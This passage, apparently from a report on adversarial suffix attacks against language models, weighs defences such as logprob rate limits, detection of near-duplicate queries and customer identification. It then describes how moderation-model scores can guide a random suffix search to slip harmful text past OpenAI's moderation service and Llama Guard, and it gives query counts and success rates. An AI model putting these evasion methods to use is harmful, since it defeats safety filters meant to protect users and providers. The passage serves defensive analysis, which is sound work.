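The main weakness of random search is that it needs many queries, so rate limits hinder it. Google at one point limited how many requests with logprobs a user could make each day. A user in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* reached the limit after three calls. At three calls a day, one PRS search of 10,000 iterations would take nine years. PAL's median of about 1,100 queries, in its most economical setting on GPT-3.5 Turbo, would take a year.

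The same user said that such a strict limit made the feature unusable. A classifier may need thousands of logprob requests a day, as many as an attack. A provider could give higher limits to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, but it would have to stop attackers from spreading a search over many accounts.

The content of the queries can also reveal an attack, because PRS sends thousands of prompts that differ only in a few tokens of gibberish. Stateful detection, a method proposed for detecting similar attacks on image classifiers, stores recent queries and looks for long runs of near-copies. Sitawarin and colleagues mentioned it as a possible defence in 2024 but thought it unclear whether it would work for language models.

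The main risk of flagging similar prompts is false alarms, because ordinary software also sends long runs of prompts that differ in only a few words. A program that uses the model to classify text, for example, repeats its instructions with every item. Those items are normally readable and vary in subject, whereas a suffix search repeats the same harmful request with improbable text. A detector that looked for all of these signs should do better than one that measured only similarity. Hayase and colleagues expect a perplexity filter to catch their suffixes, though an attacker could adapt to it, as BEAST and the restricted version of PRS do.

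Detection also depends on knowing who sent each query. Companies that resell API access often send many customers' traffic through one account. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced user profiles, which let a reseller identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict that customer without affecting the reseller's other customers. This should make enforcement easier, but the notes give no figures on how many attacks it catches.

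Neither limits nor detection would do much against transferred suffixes, because the attacker runs the long search on an open model, and RAILS then sends the target at most 20 prompts per request. These defences cover mostly the same attacks as withholding logprobs, but they let ordinary customers keep access to them.

### Scores from moderation filters

A provider can also check text with a separate moderation model, but that model's scores can guide a search just as logprobs can. Hayase and colleagues demonstrated this on OpenAI's moderation service, which was free and returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content. They appended a suffix to harmful text and randomly changed the suffix to lower the sum of the scores, without a surrogate model.

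Without a suffix, the service failed to flag 197 of the 574 harmful strings. The researchers optimised a single 20-token suffix on 20 of the strings and tested it on the other 554. After 2,000 requests to the service, 99.2% of those strings passed unflagged. A five-token suffix reached 94.8%, but took 40,000 requests. They also attacked Llama Guard, an open moderation model from Meta, with a separate 20-token suffix for each string, and 87% passed after 320 queries.

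The obvious remedy is to return only whether the text was flagged, which gives the search much less information. These results apply most directly to filters that check what users write. To get past a filter on the model's replies, an attacker would have to make the model write the suffix as well as the harmful text.
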